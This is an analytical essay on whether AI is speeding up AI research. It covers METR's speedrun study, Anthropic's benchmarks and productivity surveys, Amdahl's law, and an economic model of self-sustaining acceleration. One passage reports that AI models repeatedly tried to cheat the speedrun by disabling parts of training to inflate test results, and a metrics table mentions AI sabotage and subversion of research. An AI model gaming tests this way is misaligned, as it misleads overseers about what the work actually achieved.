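METR compares AI agents with people using the expenditure horizon, the budget at which both produce the same improvement. Suppose each $2,500 of human work buys a 1% improvement. An agent usually finds a few easy gains cheaply and then slows down. If the agent and the person have both gained 1.3% after spending $3,300, the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,300. The agent is the better buy until spending reaches that amount, after which the person is.

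The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation between training runs. GPT-5.5 achieved a real improvement of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At the estimated human rate, spending $10,000 would have produced an improvement of about 4%.

The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but many were unoriginal. He called one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 the "coolest one" and considered most of the others adjustments to settings. The models also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. This improved the test result but would have been useless in practice, and someone has to catch such tricks before counting the gains.

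METR concluded that AI working alone had barely contributed to the speedrun's progress, since the human effort behind it was worth an estimated $250,000 in total. METR stresses that the human figures are very uncertain, and they are hard to reconcile. A 33-fold speed-up takes about 350 steps of 1%, which would cost nearly $900,000 at $2,500 each. The $250,000 total makes sense if the early gains cost much less than recent ones.

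Prime Intellect's agents had similarly modest success, with a 2% gain. But METR's study did not include Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or any later models. It also tested only AI working alone, while most AI researchers use AI as a tool. A person who knows when to use an agent might do better than either working alone. METR is cautious about this because its earlier work found that people with AI sometimes did worse than people without it.

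### Why Anthropic measured a 52-fold gain

Anthropic's own test of efficiency work gives a very different impression. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up was about 3-fold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52-fold for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

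Most of the difference between 52-fold and 1.5% comes from the starting point. Anthropic's model begins with code that has a lot of room for improvement, while METR's agents began with the most obvious improvements already in place, including many standard techniques from published papers. At the speedrun's rate, a 4-fold improvement, or about 140 steps of 1%, would take more than 2,200 hours of human work. On Anthropic's code, a skilled person achieves that in a working day or less. An hour of human work without AI therefore went several hundred times further there.

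The two tasks also reward different skills. A model can make code faster by rewriting it, timing it and trying again, and on slow code each success is obvious. In the speedrun, entrants may change the training method itself. An improvement of 1% can be smaller than the normal variation between runs, so an agent needs many repetitions to check whether it is real.

Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold result as a real-world training speed-up and considers the comparison between models more informative. This is fair, because the task stayed the same while the models improved from below the human result to far above it. But the result does not show that Claude is 13 times better than a person, because the human figure of 4-fold is for a few hours of work, and a person with several weeks would get well past it.

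A laboratory probably has both untuned and heavily tuned code. Researchers write new experiments quickly and rarely tune them, so agents can find large savings there. Engineers have already spent years tuning the code for the biggest training runs. An agent might therefore make many small experiments much cheaper while barely reducing the cost of the final run.

### Open research questions

Both of these tests have a clear score, but many research questions do not. This problem was already apparent in 2024, when AI assistance in programming mostly meant tools such as GitHub Copilot. Researchers interviewed that year for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* suggested that tests of AI should include harder open-ended tasks and measure reliability in more detail.

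In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude agents ran a research project from start to finish. The agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another.

The score measured how much of the gap was closed between a floor, the weak supervisor's performance alone, and a ceiling, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 90% (again, invented numbers), the humans would reach about 67% and the agents about 89%.

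The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells, so it is unclear how much of the 97% came from a general discovery rather than from skill at raising one score.

Kirgis and colleagues set a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents were unlikely to have seen the answers in their training data. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

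Two case studies cannot establish a success rate, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. But the result fits the division between research engineers and research scientists, with agents doing the engineers' job and failing at the scientists'. Narayanan, whose group has studied agents on open-ended research, lists creativity and judgement among their limitations. He adds that AI may overcome these limitations in the near future, and his argument does not depend on them.

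### Better measurements

Toner and colleagues warn that public evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics that would fill some of the gaps. Several concern oversight, meaning whether people still understand and control the research.

| Proposed metric | What the public has |
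|---|---|
| AI's scores on AI research tasks | Companies commonly report them, mostly for software engineering |
| People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | A few studies, including METR's on the speedrun (without mixed teams) |
| Whether oversight would catch an AI told to sabotage research | Some related tests, which may not match real working conditions |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage or cheating | Several companies publish results when they release a model |
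| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Estimates by outside researchers |
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | Occasional polls, including Anthropic's |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Companies first need to design surveys |
| How researchers divide their time | Companies first need suitable tracking software |
| Share of AI-generated work with defects | One related analysis by Anthropic, of bugs behind past incidents |
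| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Anthropic's count of blocked decisions, a broader category |
| Number of AI researchers and spread of their performance | Outsiders can estimate the number from public sources |
| How compute is divided between activities | Fragments, such as the 6% of Anthropic's research compute that went to safety work in one July week |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Companies still need to calculate and report it |
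| What AI may do without human approval | Companies still need to collect the permissions across their teams |

The published data therefore mostly cover what AI can do and what staff think of it, and staff opinion is weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

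Measurements of how researchers spend their time would bear more directly on premise 3. If engineers spent 60% of their week writing code in 2024 and spend 10% now, agents have taken over work that the engineers used to do. If engineers write as much code as before and agents write nine times that amount, the agents have only added more code. AI could be writing 90% of the code in both cases.

Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking compute as a share of research spending, because a lab that replaces staff with agents will spend more on chips relative to wages. The share would also rise if the lab trained larger models, which is one reason they recommend reading the metrics together. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to keep publishing its figures and to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics.

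## Faster researchers and faster progress are different things

The feedback loop speeds up only if the work AI takes on leads to better AI sooner. Evidence for this usually measures one of three quantities. Output is how much people produce, such as lines of code, finished tasks or papers. Uplift is how many times faster a person or team works with AI than without it. The pace of progress is how quickly AI improves, at one company or across the field.

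Researchers can work much faster without speeding up progress by as much. Suppose an engineer who used to write one software tool a month now writes eight with an agent's help. Her output is eight times higher, but six of the tools are conveniences she would never have written by hand, so she does her necessary work only twice as fast. If the next model depends on a training run that takes three months whatever she does, it won't arrive any sooner.

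### More code

Merged code per engineer at Anthropic stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It rose in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as agents worked longer on their own. Anthropic calls the resulting eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain.

One of Anthropic's own examples suggests why. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that they would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic lists this among the work that would not have happened without Claude, so it did not save anyone four years. The fixes made a service more reliable but probably did little to speed up development of the next model.

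Output has also jumped elsewhere. GitHub, where developers keep most of the world's software, recorded roughly one billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Software is unlikely to be improving 14 times as fast.

### Amdahl's law

Making one activity much faster often speeds up the whole project only a little. The computer architect Gene Amdahl explained why in 1967, when he considered how much faster a computer becomes if extra processors speed up only part of a program. Amdahl's law also applies to research projects. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

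A hypothetical project takes 100 hours, with 60 spent writing code and running tests and 40 spent choosing ideas, reviewing code and interpreting results. One Anthropic employee says the models carry out people's ideas about ten times faster than before. At that speed, the 60 hours become 6 and the project takes 46 hours, so the team is about 2.2 times faster. Even if coding and testing took no time, the other 40 hours would remain, so the team could be at most 2.5 times faster.

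| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole project, if that share becomes 10 times faster | Whole project, if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 times faster | 1.7 times faster |
| 60% | 2.2 times faster | 2.5 times faster |
| 80% | 3.6 times faster | 5 times faster |
| 95% | 6.9 times faster | 20 times faster |

A laboratory in the second row would gain little from an even faster coding agent, but much more from one that could also do half of the remaining 40 hours of work, which would move it to the third row.

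The law assumes that the rest of the work takes as long as before, but it can take more or less time. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code. If review took 10 of the 40 slow hours and now takes 30, the project needs 66 hours and the team is only 1.5 times faster. A team can also shorten the 40 hours by changing how it works. If experiments take little effort, researchers might run five of them instead of spending a day deciding which one is best, provided they have enough computing power.

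### Developers who thought they were faster

People's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be badly wrong. In a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in codebases they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

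The slowdown finding is out of date, because the tools of early 2025 could do much less than today's agents. The misjudgement still matters, since laboratories continue to rely on what their staff tell them.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and the latest tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they do not consider its data reliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. AI probably helps these developers most, so their absence makes the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who was willing to join. And some participants ran several agents at once. If a developer starts three agents, answers her email for an hour and then checks all three results, it is unclear how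 long each task took her.

Randomised trials of AI tools will become less reliable as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it. Researchers already have no trustworthy randomised estimate of how much current agents speed up experienced developers, and most published figures for AI laboratories come from staff surveys.

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which makes it a better measure of uplift than the amount of code written. Anthropic still thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings about self-reports.

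The Indian Express reports that by October 2026, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated an average gain of about 12-fold, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These estimates came from informal Slack polls and interviews. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as a faster company.

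### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

METR's investigation of Anthropic produced the best public estimate of how fast a laboratory is progressing. METR relied partly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Measure at Anthropic | What it measures | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | Output | 8-fold |
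| Staff estimates, March 2026 | Uplift | about 4-fold |
| Staff estimates, October 2026 | Uplift | about 12-fold |
| Yearly rise in AECI since October 2025 compared with before | Pace of progress | 1.9-fold |

Amdahl's law could reconcile the last two rows. If staff were 12 times faster at half of the work that determines Anthropic's pace and no faster at the other half, the company would move about 1.8 times faster. But staff may have overestimated how much AI sped them up, as METR's developers did.

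The 1.9-fold figure has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

METR also concedes that the index could exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. For example, if a company normally gains 12 points a year but gained only 8 in the comparison period, a return to 12 would look like a 1.5-fold acceleration.

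Anthropic's estimates have risen over a few months. Its safety policy has a threshold that is reached when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model in September 2026, reported no sustained doubling that the company could attribute to AI. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold. The estimate in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7-fold. METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi concedes that, on the public models alone, one can argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

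Even if Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI may not have caused all of the increase. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would have contributed 0.8, and Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without it. AI would therefore have made the company about 1.7 times faster (2 divided by 1.2), short of the twofold threshold. The uncertainty is wide, however, and METR's evidence is also consistent with Anthropic having crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, thinks it has.

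On 9 November 2026, Anthropic stated in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its planned stock-market listing, it declared the threshold met based on what it expects from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about a single model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

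### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A wave of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these could not account for how long it has lasted. This argument works by elimination, so it could fail if the list of alternatives is incomplete. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew afterwards. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version.

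Naam argues that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with the leading models. A laboratory that starts behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that others have already found, without the frontier moving any faster. METR's estimate falls to 1.4-fold when it includes models from other laboratories, as it would if catching up explained part of the gain. But it would also fall if Anthropic were ahead of its rivals in using AI for research.

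The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer the other explanation, that faster growth in spending and other inputs accounts for much of the acceleration. This could be true even though METR ruled out training compute, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. But Naam acknowledges that their analysis does not settle how much of the gain came from AI.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to the history of four measures of AI capability, including a straight line and a curve that steepens without limit. It then tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

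Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, considers more recent data in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. He reports Epoch AI's view that the faster trend in its index began in early 2024. That was about a year before Anthropic released Claude Code, when Claude still wrote only a few percent of the company's code, so AI agents cannot have started the trend. Todd concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. His analysis did not include the unreleased models that METR later examined.

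METR's findings are evidence that this may have changed in 2026, at least at one company. They surprised some forecasters who follow the subject closely. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### Naam's reading of OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI has published how often its models complete real research tasks inside the company, grouped by how long each task would take a person. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam uses these figures to argue that benchmarks are misleading. Even on tasks under 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. From January to July 2026, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average for the period.

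Naam compares this with METR's time horizon. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five extra points on its index mean a doubled horizon. By that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol should complete 80% of four-hour tasks, which are 16 times longer than what OpenAI saw in practice. In his November update, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, Naam puts the real horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

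Part of this gap comes from how METR counts time. Its task lengths describe how long a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume an expert, this difference could shrink the gap from 33-fold to about 3-fold. But the difference cannot explain the lack of growth, because horizons that double every four months should more than triple in seven, and a constant correction would not change that trend. One possible explanation is that researchers gave the agents harder work as the models improved, so a 15-minute task in July was more demanding than one in January.

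Naam's figures are good evidence against the idea that agents will soon be able to run a research project from start to finish, since a project consists of many tasks in a row. If an agent succeeds at each step 86% of the time and every step has to work, it completes ten steps without help about 22% of the time. But the figures don't measure how much time people save. Suppose an agent attempts a task that would take an engineer four hours, and she spends 20 minutes correcting the result. The agent has failed Naam's test, but she has still saved more than three and a half hours.

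Naam's evidence is compatible with METR's. METR found that Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from AI that assists researchers, and Naam accepts that AI already makes researchers more productive. He calls it irresponsible that Anthropic, which expects AI to double its pace, has not published comparable data.

### The production-progress paradox

A more pessimistic argument is that extra output can slow a field down. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Could AI slow science?* starts from what they call the production-progress paradox. Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, yet by the available measures progress has stayed constant or slowed.

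Park and colleagues classed a paper as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. The number of disruptive papers has stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers has soared. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. The scientists rated the later discoveries about as important as the earlier ones, although science had gained vastly more money and people. Matt Clancy found that 90% of the work that won Nobel prizes in 1970 was less than 20 years old, compared with 50% in 2015.

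Each of these measures is open to criticism. The test for disruptive papers misses AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and is widely seen as a breakthrough. Clancy's result might mean that committees now take longer to recognise important work. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is very clear that progress has slowed relative to the money and people going into science, but less clear that it has slowed overall. Most of the evidence also comes from before researchers had chatbots, so it shows that production can grow faster than progress, but not how AI affects either.

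Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why AI might make researchers faster without making progress faster. Scientists can read only so many papers a year, so when far more appear, they fall back on work that is already famous and are less likely to notice new ideas. Universities judge researchers partly by how much they publish, which favours safe papers over risky ones. AI makes it easier to publish more, and it lets people use methods they do not fully understand. Even before generative AI, errors in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the push to produce more to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay. In terms of Amdahl's law, the extra output slows the part of the work that was already limiting progress.

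AI research seems less exposed to this than most science because an AI laboratory works much more like an engineering company. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in engineering, tests and customers expose mistakes quickly, and companies that do not fix them lose business, whereas an error in a scientific paper can survive for years. AI developers can run a new optimiser to check whether it lowers a model's loss for the same amount of compute. Anthropic also says that it does not reward staff for how much code they write, so its engineers have less reason to chase volume than academics who need publications.

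Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compares AI research to mathematics, where AI has improved very quickly because people can check the answers and models can practise thousands of times. He thinks much of the remaining progress consists of easy gains that a persistent AI could make by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields.

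But quick checks only help with questions whose answers can be scored. An improvement found on a small model may disappear on a full-size one, and a better benchmark result may not carry over to messy work. Laboratories, like readers, also have to choose what deserves attention. Anthropic reports that its staff, working with highly capable models, now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue.

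Research can also get harder even when progress is clearly measured. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Bloom and colleagues, who found that progress per researcher has fallen in semiconductors, agriculture and medicine. Chipmakers had an unusually clear target in Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but they met it for decades only by employing more and more researchers. Garicano and Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find too. If so, a laboratory would need larger and larger productivity gains from AI just to keep its present pace.

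## When the feedback loop would sustain itself

Better AI makes AI research faster, but every discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make. The loop can sustain itself only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of making new discoveries.

Good (1965) argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that the feedback loop would sustain itself. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

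Good's definition implies a better machine but not an explosion, because he left out how long each improvement takes. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in a 2025 report for Forethought. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that 18. The two researchers need three months for the next doubling, and the four that follow need four and a half, so progress slows. If each doubling instead requires only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months.

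AI designs better AI in both versions, but Good's conclusion also requires that the designers improve at least as fast as ideas become harder to find. In the toy model, the two effects balance when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

The philosopher David Chalmers stated a similar premise as the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treated it as an open question and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behavior depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. While *k* was below one, pulling out a control rod raised the neutron level until it settled at a new steady value.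 At a *k* of just 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until Fermi stopped the reaction. Similarly, a laboratory whose pace rises with each new model could still be below the point where the loop sustains itself.

Yudkowsky gave arguments for both outcomes. On most interesting problems in computer science, each further gain takes exponentially more computing, which suggests that self-improvement would fizzle. But human evolution apparently did not need exponentially more selection to produce much cleverer species, and AI can change its own "brain", which people never could. The evidence from evolution is indirect, since it doesn't show how hard the next improvement to a training method will be. Yudkowsky thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to calculate its *k* as Fermi had done for uranium. Economists have since tried to estimate a similar quantity.

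### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

People disagree about whether AI is "recursively self-improving" partly because they define the term differently. In a July 2026 note, two researchers at METR sorted the definitions in use. All of them involve AI's capabilities feeding back into improvements to AI, but they differ on how strong or autonomous the feedback has to be.

| Who uses the definition | What counts | Has it happened? |
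|---|---|---|
| Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk | Any feedback from AI's capabilities to its own improvement | Yes, since laboratories use their models to build the next ones |
| The AI researcher Nathan Lambert | Feedback strong enough for the growth rate itself to keep rising | Uncertain, and the rough estimates below suggest not yet |
| Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* | AI that improves itself with the whole process automated | No, since people still set priorities and approve results |

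Under the loosest definition of recursive self-improvement, a compiler that recompiles itself and software that helps design faster chips also count. People who use different definitions can therefore disagree about whether a laboratory has achieved it, even if they agree on all the facts.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term for this reason. They ask whether AI progress speeds up even when staff, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They distinguish this from "R&D automatability", the point at which AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost. A laboratory might reach that point and still employ researchers, because of regulation or because organisations change slowly. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time.

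Automating all of AI research is neither sufficient nor necessary for self-sustaining acceleration. Even a fully automated laboratory will slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. Progress could also keep speeding up while people still do part of the work, if each better model raises their productivity enough.

The acceleration is also hard to observe because it must occur while outside inputs stay fixed, and no leading laboratory has kept them fixed. METR found that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before, but the company was adding staff and chips during that period. The loop sustains itself only if the faster pace leads to a still faster one, so even a doubling caused entirely by AI could be a single step up, as when Fermi pulled the rod out a little.

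### Deriving the condition

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In it, the number of new ideas depends on how many researchers there are and on the ideas that people already have. For AI, the stock of ideas is algorithmic efficiency, *A*. In its usual form, the model is:

new efficiency per year = *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>φ</sup>

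*L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much progress speeds up when researchers are added, though the speedup may be less than proportional if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) determines how past progress affects present work. It is higher if earlier discoveries give researchers better tools, and lower, perhaps negative, if those discoveries used up the easy ideas. φ is an elasticity, so when *A* rises by 1%, new efficiency per year changes by about φ%.

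The growth rate is new efficiency divided by existing efficiency. If efficiency rises from 100 to 110 in a year, it grows by 10%. Once it reaches 200, it has to rise by 20 a year to keep the same growth rate. Yearly gains must therefore double whenever efficiency doubles, so φ must be at least one. If φ is below one, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises, unless the laboratory hires more researchers.

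Economists find that φ is well below one in industries from farming to semiconductors. Studies of software and AI algorithms also suggest that past ideas alone could not keep progress accelerating.

AI's contribution gives efficiency another way to affect research. Higher efficiency, combined with training compute, produces a more capable model, and a more capable model helps find further efficiency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that efficiency rises by 1%:

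- Past ideas directly increase new efficiency by 0.5%, so φ is 0.5.
- The higher efficiency also makes the model 2% more capable, and each 1% of extra capability increases new efficiency by 0.2%. This adds 0.4%.

New efficiency therefore rises by 0.9% in total. The two numbers on the capability path are multiplied because one change leads to the other, and the result is added to the direct effect because both happen at once. In general:

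total elasticity = self-feedback + (capability gained from efficiency × new efficiency gained from capability)

In this example the total is 0.9, so growth fades if the laboratory adds no people or chips. If the next generation of agents is more useful, and each 1% of extra capability increases new efficiency by 0.3%, the total rises to 1.1 and growth speeds up. A self-feedback of 0.5 would have ruled out this acceleration in Jones's model, which doesn't include help from AI.

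Good's argument shows only that the part in brackets is above zero. The intelligence explosion he predicted requires the whole sum to be above one and stay there.

### What happens on either side of one

The growth rate is proportional to *A* raised to the power of the total elasticity minus one. If the elasticity is 0.8, a tenfold gain in efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 10<sup>−0.2</sup>, or about 0.63. If it is 1.2, the same gain multiplies the growth rate by 10<sup>0.2</sup>, or about 1.58. If it is exactly one, the growth rate does not change.

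These small differences add up. The table assumes that efficiency is tripling every year at the start, and that outside inputs and the elasticities then stay fixed.

| Total elasticity | Time for the first tenfold gain | Time for the second | Time for the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.7 years | 4.2 years | 6.7 years |
| 1.0 | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.2 | 1.7 years | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |

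In the last row, efficiency would become infinite after about four and a half years, which economists call an intelligence explosion. That cannot happen, and the elasticities would change long before then. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which the total rises above one for a while and then falls as AI runs out of things it is good at improving, or as compute, data or human judgement becomes scarce.

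Other feedback loops can add to the main one. When engineers make models cheaper to run, a laboratory can use more copies for research, including research on making them cheaper still. Better AI also brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. These loops could push the total above one even if the main loop alone falls short. But the revenue and investment loop takes longer, and the loop from cheaper models currently looks weak, judging by how soon METR's agents ran out of improvements on the NanoGPT speedrun.

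An acceleration could also be narrow. To sustain the loop, AI only has to get better at improving algorithms, and that work is unusually easy to check. AI might become extremely good at optimisation and mathematics while its usefulness for other work grows at the old pace. The total elasticity would then be above one, but the wider economy would not speed up to match.

### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

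Nobody can observe all of these elasticities directly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity called research effort, and rearrange the condition into three factors:

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, measured over a period when both rates were steady. Ho and colleagues' work implies that efficiency roughly tripled each year. Staff and experimental chips at the leading laboratories also grew by very roughly three times a year, which gives a return of one. At that return, a laboratory that doubles its efficiency needs twice the research effort to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

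The last factor comes from comparing models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with their training compute. If capability is the exponential of the ECI score, the slope is about 6.5. This gives the 4.5 points for each doubling of efficiency, assuming that efficiency helps a model as much as compute does.

The first and last factors multiply to 6.5, so the middle one must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for the loop to sustain itself. Each extra ECI point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%. For example, a laboratory that has just doubled its efficiency needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same pace. Its new model is 4.5 points better, so the loop can continue without new staff or chips if each point adds about 15% to research effort.

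By this calculation, Anthropic would meet the condition if the one-point step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, the economists look at the period since Anthropic released Claude Code alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. There was no conclusive evidence then that AI sped engineers up. By March 2026, Anthropic's research staff put their gain at about fourfold. Compounded over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that is about 9% a point. Productivity would have had to rise almost 12-fold to meet the condition throughout the period.

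### How much the estimates could change

The METR note calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. It relies on staff estimates, which even Anthropic thinks are somewhat inflated. It also treats a gain in people's productivity as an equal gain in total research effort, although much of that effort is computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If that share applies here, and the inputs combine in the standard way, a fourfold gain in people's productivity would raise total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% a point, which is far below the threshold.

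The calculation also uses survey answers about one model, Claude Mythos Preview, but counts ECI points up to another, Claude Opus 4.8, so the true gap could be more or less than 16 points.

The result can also be checked without surveys. In the formula for effective AI labour, γ sets how much a better model counts relative to more copies. The research effort gained per point then equals γ multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend more than half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach 15% a point, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would not quite be enough. No laboratory publishes this share and the estimates of γ are shaky, but this check also suggests that the loop was below the threshold.

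But an average over 16 points may not reflect a recent change. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four. The average gain would be 9% a point, but the gain over the last four would be 19% a point, above the threshold. The economists think the effect of each point is rising, since better models have become much more useful to researchers. The 12-fold gain in Anthropic's informal polls of October 2026 would just reach the threshold if spread over 16 points, but staff were using a stronger model by then, so it has to be spread over more.

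The threshold is uncertain as well, because it depends on the return to research. The table applies the same calculation to different growth rates.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 0.7 | 23% |

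Published estimates for recent models range from 2.5-fold to 10-fold, while the 5-fold growth in effort is hypothetical. With the 10-fold estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough, but 3% would not. Most of this uncertainty would disappear if laboratories published each model's training compute and how they divided their research spending.

The slope of 6.5 may also be too steep for this purpose, because it describes what happened when laboratories used more compute. Given Gundlach and colleagues' findings on scale, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips might gain less.

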